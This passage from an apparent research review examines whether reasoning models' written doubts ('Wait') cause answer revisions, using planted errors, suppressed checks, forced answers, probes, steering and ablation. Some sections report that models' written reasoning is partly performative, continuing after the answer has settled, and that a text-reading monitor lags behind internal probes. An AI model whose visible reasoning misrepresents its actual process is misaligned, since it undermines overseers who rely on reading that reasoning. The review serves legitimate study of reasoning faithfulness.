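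In two further experiments on the same step, the researchers examined the model's internal processing. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. The researchers let the early layers process the original number and swapped in activations for the altered number only at a later layer. Swaps in layers 5 to 19 usually made the next number follow the alteration, while earlier and later swaps usually did not. Late swaps presumably come after the model has computed its output. To explain the early swaps, the researchers propose that the first few layers detect the inconsistency and the later layers then rely less on the altered number.

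In the other experiment, the researchers fixed the model's attention weights by recording attention patterns from 20 other additions and imposing them on traces with an altered number.

| Attention pattern | Next number followed the alteration |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed, from traces with an alteration | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

(The last figure equals the rate of open corrections by coincidence.) Fixing the attention doesn't by itself raise the rate, as the middle row shows. The altered number seems to make the model draw on different text. In an ordinary trace, where nothing conflicts, the model probably relies on the written partial sum much more than the 21.1% suggests.

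The researchers chose this step because the pattern is clearest there. At the step where the model first restates the total, fixing the attention to either kind of pattern lowered the rate. Imposing attention from another problem is also an unnatural edit, and the task is easy enough that the model may not need the trace.

One of their supplementary tests used a direction in activation space that earlier research had found makes a model backtrack more. Subtracting it from the activations at the altered number raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, as if the edit had become less suspect. But the activations of altered numbers did not, on average, lie further along this direction than those of unaltered ones, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

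If editing a model's text makes the model more likely to notice an error, experiments with planted errors will overstate how well models catch their own. An experimenter's error often contradicts the text around it, while a model's own error follows from whatever the model computed at that point. This would fit Phan and colleagues' finding that the models they tested often recovered silently from planted errors but rarely did so from their own.

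Edits can also make a step look less important than it is. A step could get a low True-Thinking Score because the model doesn't use a number after it is altered, even though it would normally use the original. Altering the context as well removes some of the conflict between the step and its context, but each number gets its own random offset, so the edited steps are still inconsistent with one another and with the question.

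### Suppressing checks

Another kind of edit stops the model from carrying out a check. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, first measured how often checks find an error. They had GPT-5 label the steps in several reasoning models' traces on competition mathematics. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it.

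They then built a detector for sentences that begin a recheck. Each time it found one, they inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step", and the model continued from there. In a selective version, they first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks among 10,000 from earlier problems, and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of those had merely confirmed a result. Neither version targeted sentences that change the overall approach.

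The table shows the reported average accuracy on five sets of problems.

| Model | No suppression | All detected checks | Only checks judged unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Suppressing every detected check cost 1.4 to 2.5 points and shortened the traces by 11% to 13%. Selective suppression shortened them by 8% to 9% and left accuracy about the same. (The reported averages are not the plain means of the five results. Plain means give losses of 1.2 to 2.3 points for full suppression, and changes between −0.8 and +0.9 for the selective version.)

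The small gains from selective suppression may well be noise. QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME and lost 2.9 on the 2025 AIME, and each year's competition has only 30 problems. Full suppression had a more consistent effect, lowering accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and problem set. Checks evidently help overall, even though most of them find nothing.

These results are stronger evidence about the checks than about the sentences that announce them, because the text is inserted after the model has written something like "Let me check". The announcement stays in the trace and only the check is removed. The inserted text also states that the result needs no further checking. When the result is wrong, that statement could mislead the model, so it may account for some of the accuracy lost, along with the missing check.

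The wording of the insertion also matters. When the researchers inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote another "Wait" and restarted the check. The resilience score measures this persistence. The firmer wording worked more often but didn't always prevent these loops, so the researchers broke them by switching the detector off for three steps after each intervention. Because the model could check during those steps, even "full" suppression let some checks through. A model that made no checks might lose more accuracy than the table shows.

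## Truncation: whether the answer was settled before the doubt was voiced

Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-20B already had the right total when it reached a planted error, which would have left little for the subsequent "Wait" to correct. Experimenters can check for this by forcing the model to answer partway through the trace. If the forced answer is the same before and after a doubt and matches the final answer, the doubt probably had little effect on the answer.

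### A curve of forced answers

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version of this test called early answering. The researchers reasoned that if further steps no longer change the answer, it was already settled when the model wrote them. With current reasoning models, experimenters cut the trace and insert the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer.

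Doing this after every sentence gives a curve of the model's answer at each point in the trace. For the trace about Mira's pens, the curve might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Trace cut after | Forced answer is 59 | Forced answer is 69 |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 5% | 15% |
| "Seven boxes of 12 make 74 pens" | 70% | 10% |
| "74 − 15 = 59" | 96% | 2% |
| "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" | 85% | 8% |
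| "7 × 12 = 84" | 4% | 90% |
| "84 − 15 = 69" | 1% | 98% |

Here the model expresses doubt while the forced answer is still wrong. If it had multiplied correctly, reached 69 and then written "Wait, let me check the multiplication", the curve would probably have stayed near 98% throughout the check.

Truncating a long trace at every step requires hundreds of forced answers, so researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict, from any opening part of a trace, which of four options the model would finally choose. Their probe combines the activations of many tokens and learns how much weight to give each. On DeepSeek-R1's traces, it was right 88% of the time, averaged over positions. A probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time, hardly better than one trained on random labels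 (28%). Information about the answer seems to be concentrated at particular tokens.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to find the sentence at which the final answer takes hold. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on four datasets: MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic. Let pᵢ be the model's confidence when the trace stops after sentence i. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

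Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the i for which Δᵢ is largest

In the pens example, the boundary is "7 × 12 = 84", where the probability of answering 69 jumps from 8% to 90%. The doubt comes just before this, but truncation doesn't attribute the jump to it, for the same reason that forced answers and resampling gave different results in *Thought Anchors*.

(The paper is inconsistent about what pᵢ measures. The main text uses the probability of whichever answer token is most likely, while an appendix uses that of the first token of the trace's final answer. Only the appendix's version guarantees that the largest jump is a jump towards the final answer.)

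The change is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depends mainly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's. For Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, a probe trained to detect the boundary would have saved a median of 48% of the tokens, so the boundary typically came by about the midpoint. In every trace the researchers kept, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its no-reasoning and full-trace levels.

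Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the process without affecting the outcome. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5, then forced the model to answer.

| Numbers altered | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

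The comparison is uneven because when the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, which left the model no later check. When they altered numbers after the boundary, they left the earlier part intact, so the 95% shows only that the model can do without the later numbers when it has the earlier ones. The later text still has some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Like the True-Thinking Score, this test does not cover doubts that contain no numbers.

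The researchers found that sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words appear at similar rates before and after the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences, for example, began with "but" in either part. A reader therefore can't tell from the wording whether the answer is still open. If the rates are equal, the share of these sentences that comes after the boundary is about the same as the share of the text after it, which would be 77% to 87% for Gemma and 32% to 57% for gpt-oss-20b.

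Other studies also find that models often keep deliberating over an answer that doesn't change. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer about eight times per rollout, but about 87% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into probabilities for the next token. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the activations and the text agreed at only 61.9% of steps on whether the answer had arrived. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the activation measure was barely changing while the text continued. Their measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one, which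 is when a doubt could help most.

### Answers that the model does revise

Forced answers change before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues call a forced answer a mid-guess if the model is confident in it but it differs from the final answer. They found at least one mid-guess in about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces. These guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306).

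The guesses don't seem to be random products of the forcing. The median overlap between two traces on the same problem was 0.71, where 1 means that both contained exactly the same guesses. Something about each problem repeatedly leads the model to the same tentative answers, which it then abandons.

But a model can abandon an early answer without correcting a mistake. On the AIME, Gemma often gave a partial result when forced to answer early, such as 21 in a trace whose final answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. It could get from 21 to 70 just by finishing the calculation, without doubting its earlier work. To link such revisions to backtracking, an experimenter would need to check whether a backtracking sentence came between the two answers, and then whether the answer still changed without that sentence.

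### Early answers on easy questions

Boppana and colleagues tested two larger models, the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests factual recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning. The researchers compared their probes and forced answers with a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor read the trace so far and either predicted the model's choice or reported that the text didn't yet indicate one.

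On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, but the monitor did so only later. For example, when R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

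On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved together. To compare the two benchmarks, the researchers calculated the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over the trace, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

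This fits *First Try Matters* (2025), the study of candidate answers from the section on observation. Models in that study reflected more after their first answer when the problems were easier.

Scalena and colleagues, by contrast, found that the model matters more than the difficulty of the task. The disagreement may arise because they dropped every trace on a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed many of the easy recall questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers, and left mostly problems for which the model needed at least part of its trace.

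### Doubts in confident and unconfident traces

A model that voiced doubts only for show might do so equally often whether or not it was sure of its answer. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Redux. They classed a trace as highly confident if the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The monitor marked inflection points, which include explicit backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations such as "But wait". The table gives the number of inflection points per reasoning step, where a step is a paragraph.

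| | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all inflection points | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracking only | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, all inflection points | 0.053 | 0.096 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, backtracking only | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Inflection points were about twice as common in the less confident traces. This is a much weaker pattern than the abstract's claim, mentioned in the first section, that they occur "almost exclusively" where belief shifts a lot. Based on the overall rates, highly confident traces contained roughly 15% of R1's inflection points and 10% of GPT-OSS's. The less confident group can also include traces without large shifts, such as one in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout.

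Difficulty is a confounder here too, so a twofold difference between traces doesn't show that any particular doubt accompanied a change of answer.

The researchers therefore checked whether inflection points clustered within ten steps of a belief shift, which they defined as a change of at least 20% in the probe's confidence between consecutive steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. GPQA-Diamond showed no such pattern. An inflection point did not make a later shift much more likely in either dataset.

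The results for GPT-OSS were different. On MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59% of belief shifts and appeared in 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond, inflection points were more common in stretches without a shift than after one. Both datasets also showed signs of inflection points coming before shifts. The results changed considerably with the window size and threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple pattern holds.

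These results don't indicate whether the shift or the doubt comes first. The common-cause and relay accounts would fit better if the shift did, and the trigger account if the doubt did. Even a consistent order would be weak evidence, because a probe may detect a change some time after it begins.

The two studies are compatible if hesitant wording depends more on the question than on the point in the trace. A question that leaves the model unsure may produce more doubts throughout the trace, even after the answer has settled. Doubts would then be more common in unconfident traces, as Boppana and colleagues found, and about equally common on both sides of the boundary within a trace, as Scalena and colleagues found. This would also explain why doubts and belief shifts don't coincide step by step.

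On this reading, most doubts voiced after the answer has settled have no effect. Doubts voiced earlier might affect the answer, but truncation can't show whether they cause a revision or merely accompany it. For example, Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the resulting answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

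### The answer now and the answer later

A forced answer is the answer a model gives when it is made to stop reasoning, and it can be very different from what the model would write if it continued. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured both from the same prefixes. They selected 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gave the right forced answer on MATH-500, regardless of how the original traces ended, and had the model continue four times from each.

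Continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At 348 of the truncation points, all four continuations reached the correct answer. This is good evidence that further reasoning rarely overturns a right answer, at least in this model.

The researchers then inserted false doubts at some of these points. In one sentence, they claimed there was an error and gave a specific wrong answer as the correct one. In another, they claimed that an earlier step was wrong and that the model would redo the solution, but gave no answer.

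| | Forced answer right | Final answer right | Final answer right without the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt that names a wrong answer (90 points) | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
| Doubt that names no answer (96 points) | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

Judged by forced answers, the doubt that named a wrong answer was devastating: the model repeated that answer 64.4% of the time. But when it was free to continue, it ended with that answer only 5.0% of the time. The forced-answer curve would have recorded a large change of belief that had almost no effect on the outcome. (The non-reasoning models that Theron tested coped much less well with doubts after correct steps, so this resilience may depend on training.)

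The model had the right answer at every point in the experiment, so a doubt could only hurt or have no effect. The result therefore doesn't show that doubts in general have no effect. A fair test of whether they help would also insert them where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

Forcing an answer is an unusual intervention. Zhou and colleagues cut 160 traces and closed the reasoning block, but left out the words that prompt an answer. In 69% of cases, the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens and tended to resume its reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced one were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7% of the time. The forced answer may therefore be a guess that the model would not have offered by itself.

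Probes such as Boppana and colleagues' have a different limitation. They learn to predict the answer at the end of the trace, so they estimate where the model is heading, and a good estimate already allows for any corrections on the way. Write Φₜ for the probability, given the text up to step t, that the trace will end with a particular answer. Then

E[Φₜ₊₁ | text up to step t] = Φₜ

On average, a perfect forecast doesn't change from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues point out that this holds whether continuing improves the current answer or makes it worse.

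Suppose a model has written 59 for Mira's pens but almost always goes on to doubt the multiplication and correct it. A perfect forecast of the final answer would already give 69 a high probability before the doubt, and would barely change when the doubt appeared. The doubt would therefore look unnecessary even if the model could never reach 69 without it. For the same reason, a probe's steady confidence in the final answer can't show that the sentences in between are unnecessary. If the model were forced to answer before the doubt, it would still give 59, so comparing that answer with the forecast would show that the model was likely to revise it.

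### A boundary found in hindsight

Scalena and colleagues compare every forced answer with the final one, so they can place the commitment boundary only when the trace is complete. This makes it easy to underestimate the effect of later doubts. In the pens trace, "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" comes before the boundary because the model went on to correct the product. If the model had written the same words but still finished with 59, the largest rise would have been at "Seven boxes of 12 make 74 pens", and the doubt would have come after the boundary. The boundary tends to fall after a doubt that changes the answer, so the doubts that come after the boundary are mostly those that failed to change it.

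Stopping rules avoid this problem because they use only the trace so far. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), for example, the software forces a trial answer whenever the model switches lines of thought, and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough in that answer. Scalena and colleagues tried a similar rule with a probe on gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces. Stopping as soon as the probe detected a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Much of the later text is therefore dispensable, but the lost accuracy suggests that either some of the text still matters after the model seems to have settled on an answer, or the probe sometimes fires too soon.

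The boundary may also look abrupt partly because the model was forced to answer at each cut. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used puzzles with several valid solutions. The researchers cut each trace at every tenth of its length, sampled 16 free continuations from each cut, and counted how many ended with the original solution. That share rose gradually over much of the reasoning, with a jump where the model first tried out an assignment. The tasks were different, but free continuations can show gradual changes in the odds of each answer, which are hidden when only the most likely forced answer is recorded.

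Scalena and colleagues filtered out some of the cases that matter most here. They dropped questions that the model could answer without reasoning, and kept a trace only if it raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. A trace that ends with a confident wrong answer can't meet that condition, so the sample leaves out traces in which a doubt led the model to abandon a right answer. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the confidence score can't distinguish the two. This last filter removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on the AIME.

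A better test would choose points without looking at the ending, as Zhou and colleagues did, but would include wrong answers as well as right ones. Wherever the model's next sentence was a doubt, the experimenter could resample the rest of the trace with and without it. If the forced answer was already stable and the final answers matched in both batches, that doubt would have had no effect on the final answer.

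## Internal signals that precede the sentence

Forced answers show what a model would answer if it had to stop, but not why it backtracks when it continues. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the model's activations before it writes "Wait".

### Reading and changing activations

One layer's activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

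If a probe can predict from the model's activations whether the next sentence will backtrack, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

A steering direction is a pattern in the activations that accompanies some behaviour. Researchers usually find one by averaging the activations h in places where the behaviour occurs and subtracting the average from other places. They then add a multiple of the result to the activations while the model is writing:

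v = mean(h before backtracking) − mean(h elsewhere)

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make backtracking more common, and a negative α should make it rarer.

Ablation removes a signal, for example by deleting the component of h along v. If the behaviour then changes, either the signal contributed to it or the removal damaged something else.

### Predicting a doubt before the model writes it

A workshop study, *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026), found that 3% to 10% of the chunks in reasoning traces backtrack, and that these chunks tend to cluster. Probes on activations were better than text features both at detecting backtracking and at predicting whether it would begin in the next chunk. The best probe caught 47% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of other chunks.

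If 5% of chunks backtrack, 50 out of 1,000 will. The probe would catch about 24 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so only a third of its alarms would be right. The activations contain advance information about backtracking, but these probes cannot come close to predicting exactly when it will happen. Because backtracking tends to occur in clusters, a probe may also be detecting a stretch where the reasoning is going badly, rather than a decision about the next sentence.

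Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReflCtrl* that uncertainty triggers these doubts. They divided a small DeepSeek model's traces into paragraphs and counted a paragraph as reflective if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me check". The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out, averaged 0.73 in paragraphs just before a reflective one and 0.60 elsewhere. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily.

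Yan and colleagues also found a "reflection direction" and used it to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The predictions had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.85 for a 14-billion-parameter model, 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.56 for QwQ-32B. But they took these readings at the token that closes the reasoning, after the reflection had ended. The readings therefore show that the direction carries information about how the trace went, but they don't show that uncertainty came before the doubts.

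Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, provide better evidence on timing. They derived a direction from 300 synthetic conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 as feedback. They compared the model's activations before and after the text satisfied the rule, within the first paragraph it wrote after discovering the rule. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B's activations dropped sharply along this direction just before the model backtracked. Steering towards the high end made backtracking rarer, and steering towards the low end made it more common.

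This direction came from a guessing game that contained no examples of backtracking, so it probably represents something more general than the word "wait". Jiang and colleagues interpret it as the model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed.

A model can also have an internal signal of error without expressing doubt. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5-3B, which has no special training in reasoning. After the first step, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text-based classifier. At most about 1% of the traces contained hedging. Attempts to correct errors using this signal mostly failed, but erasing a signal of error would not be expected to correct the arithmetic. The attempts also didn't test whether the signal could make a model express doubt.

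### Making the model write "Wait"

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that activations from before the backtracking sentence work better for steering than those at its start. They studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and measured the share of its words that were "wait" or "hmm". Steering with a direction taken about 12 tokens before backtracking raised that share from 0.7% to as much as 52.4%. Steering at the same strength with a direction taken where backtracking began raised it to 10.3%.

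A trace in which half the words are "wait" or "hmm" isn't useful reasoning. In one example, the steered model keeps returning to whether 1011 is prime without making progress. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier signal can produce these words, but not that the resulting doubts lead to revisions.

Ward and colleagues also computed a direction from the base model, the same Llama model before its reasoning training. This direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training apparently taught the model to backtrack in response to a signal that the base model already had.

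It is unclear what that signal represents. The direction was active through much of the trace. The model sometimes backtracked without it, and sometimes continued without backtracking when it was present. In a post about the work, Ward and colleagues report that tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though far less than adding the direction did. A model may therefore express more doubt partly because something has disturbed its activations.

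Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, divided the same model's activations into 32,768 features and estimated how much each contributed to the probability of "wait" as the next token:

contribution of feature j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero)

They then steered with the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most, using a prompt about finding three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening the features that lower the probability delayed the first "wait", as expected. Strengthening those that raise it also caused a slight delay, which the researchers attribute to steering too hard. Some features changed how the model reasoned. One made it return to its initial approach, and another made it repeat "I don't know".

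Troitskii and colleagues steered the model with four features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems that it had solved 81% of the time before steering. Accuracy was between 79% and 84% with the three features that lower the probability of "wait", but fell to 61% with the one that raises it. All four made the responses 21% to 45% longer. The drop to 61% may come from the strength of the steering rather than from any extra doubts.

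More than one internal signal can lead a model to backtrack. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* derived one direction from the models' ratings of their own confidence after each proposed answer. Adding it at a single token made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to signal backtracking, and subtracting it made the next word 36 to 42 points more likely to do so. A second direction, which separated final answers from earlier proposals, was about as effective, but it was almost unrelated to the first (average cosine similarity 0.028) and had little effect on the confidence ratings. Removing one signal may therefore leave another that still makes the model write "Wait".

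### Suppressing the signal

Yan and colleagues used their reflection direction to suppress reflection at the start of every paragraph. The table shows the results at the stronger of their two main suppression settings. GSM8K's grade-school problems are easier than those in MATH-500.

| Model | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 points | −31.6% | −3.84 points |
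| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 points | −32.2% | −2.22 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 points | −20.9% | −0.34 points |

Steering barely reduced QwQ-32B's accuracy, but the two smaller models did worse on the harder problems. The missing expressions of doubt may not explain all of that drop, because steering also shortened the rest of the reasoning. On GSM8K, the researchers counted reflective text separately from the rest for other small models. The reflective text shrank by 75% to 85% and the rest by 34% to 44%.

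The effect of suppressing doubt may also depend on when the doubt would have occurred. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions*, steering towards confidence from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. The researchers suggest that early overconfidence affects pivotal steps where backtracking is useful, though differences this small could be partly noise.

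*Backtracking is Decorative* (ICML 2026) argues that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. The researchers found that an internal signal drives the change of course before the model writes the interrupting word. When they removed this signal, the models backtracked about half as often but were just as accurate. This held for several model families, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

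They also mapped the mechanism in one model to four parts, which are a sensor, an evaluator of whether the reasoning is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the interrupting word. The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator. Reinforcement learning adds the gate, which is spread over many directions, so steering along a few of them doesn't reproduce it. How the gate combines its inputs depends on the domain, and they used a preregistered framework to correctly predict its sign in every domain they tested.

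This is substantial evidence against the idea that models reason better because they backtrack more. The intervention acts on the internal signal behind the doubt, so it avoids inserting sentences that don't fit their context. The result also fits Kou and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning raised accuracy in many models that rarely wrote "wait". Ward and colleagues similarly found a signal that is already present in the base model but induces backtracking only after reasoning training.

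The abstract doesn't name the models or datasets, and it gives no accuracy figures, sample sizes, margins of error or results for single traces. Without these, we can't tell how large a loss the experiment could have missed. If accuracy were near 90% and each of 500 problems were run once under each condition, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between conditions could be as large as 3.7 percentage points, which is more than the 14-billion-parameter model in *ReflCtrl* lost on MATH-500.

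Half of the backtracking also remained. Suppose 90 of every 100 backtracks only confirm an earlier result and 10 correct a mistake. Every correction survives if the ablation removes 50 of the confirmations, but about five are lost if it removes 50 backtracks at random. We could infer much less about corrections from unchanged accuracy in the first case than in the second.

### A decision made before the sentence

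Even if the model decides to backtrack before it writes "Wait", the sentence can still cause the revision. On the relay account, the sentence works like a diary entry. A person decides to write down an appointment before doing so, but may remember the appointment only because of the entry.

Take the pens trace at the point where the model has written the wrong product, 74. Suppose that its internal state leads it to write a doubt in 90% of rollouts. It then corrects the product in 80% of the rollouts with a doubt and 20% of those without one. The overall rate of correction is

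0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74%

Now suppose that an ablation halves the rate of doubt to 45% and has no other effect. The rate of correction becomes

0.45 × 80% + 0.55 × 20% = 47%

Corrections fall by 27 percentage points, entirely because the model writes the doubt less often. A probe could still have predicted the doubt from the model's internal state before the model wrote it.

Ablating the signal can't by itself show that the effect went through the sentence, because the ablation changes both the signal and the sentence. If the signal is a common cause of doubts and revisions, removing it would make both rarer even if the doubts had no effect on the revisions.

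*Backtracking is Decorative* tested whether the signal is useful by measuring accuracy. A signal that changes many later steps without improving average accuracy would give the same result. The finding is therefore compatible with Bogdan and colleagues' experiments, where uncertainty sentences had high counterfactual importance, because that score rises whether a sentence helps or harms.

### Effects that cancel out

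An average can also hide large effects on single traces. In this invented example, one version of the pens trace contains the wrong product and the other contains the right one.

| Prefix | Right answer with the signal | Right answer without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product wrong (74) | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Product right (84) | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 0 |

In the first trace, removing the signal prevents some corrections. In the second, it prevents false alarms that would have led the model away from the right answer. The signal makes a difference of 20 points in each trace, but in opposite directions, so the average doesn't change.

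To detect such effects, an experimenter would run each prefix many times with and without the signal, square the change for each trace, and average the results. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also counts random noise as an effect, so the experimenter has to subtract the amount expected from noise. In this example, with 100 rollouts per condition, noise would add about 0.0035 to a true average of 0.04 (0.2 squared), so the effect would be easy to see.

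Theron found that inserting a doubt into a model's reasoning helped after a mistake and did harm after a correct step. Such gains and losses could have cancelled out in the ablation, but it is somewhat unlikely that they would do so in several model families and in both mathematical and other reasoning. A simpler explanation is that most of the backtracking the ablation removed was rechecking that made no difference. Results for single traces could distinguish between these explanations.

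Even when effects don't cancel, an average can hide which questions lost accuracy. When Yan and colleagues suppressed reflection in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 3.2 points on easy questions, 6.8 on medium ones and 0.2 on hard ones. They sorted the questions by the model's accuracy over ten runs. If those runs also supplied the baseline, chance would have made the baseline too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, so the true loss would be smaller than reported on the easy questions and larger on the hard ones.

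### Revision without a written doubt

Some models can change their answer without writing any reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Huginn was trained to answer after different numbers of passes, so the researchers could read off the answer it would have given after each one.

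They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options, shuffled the options at random 25 times for each question, and ran 30 passes each time. They counted a reversal if one option led for at least three passes in a row and another later led for at least three in a row and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of instances when the wrong options were plausible. For example, on a question about how starfish are classified, "fish" led at first and "echinoderm" led later.

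The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals. In 72%, the model had abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 25%, but the figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third would be a better comparison. 72% is still well above a third, so the reversals clearly weren't random.

Some kinds of model can therefore revise without writing down a doubt. But Huginn can compute for longer by making more passes, while an ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers for each token and has to write more tokens instead. In an ordinary model, the text also carries intermediate results to later steps. Huginn's silent reversals make a purely internal cause of revision more plausible, but they don't show that "Wait" has no effect in a model that writes it.

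### Crossing the signal with the sentence

Resampling replaces the sentence but leaves the earlier signal in place. Ablation removes the signal, and much of the backtracking disappears with it. An experiment that varied the two independently could separate their effects:

1. Choose prefixes that end just before a backtracking sentence, regardless of whether the final answer was right.
2. Remove the signal in half of the rollouts, both over the prefix and while the model continues.
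3. Within each half, add the backtracking sentence to some rollouts and a sentence without any doubt to the others. The model should have been able to write the replacement itself.
4. Have the model finish each rollout, and record both revisions and final answers.

The table gives invented revision rates for four possible results.

| What causes the revision | Signal and sentence | Signal only | Sentence only | Neither |
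|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| The signal, independently of the sentence | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Both, separately | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| The sentence, but only when the signal is present | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first row fits both the trigger and relay accounts, because the experimenter decides whether the sentence appears. Distinguishing them would also require letting the model write its own next sentence, with and without the signal. If it expressed doubt less often without the signal, that would favour the relay account. The second row fits the common-cause account.

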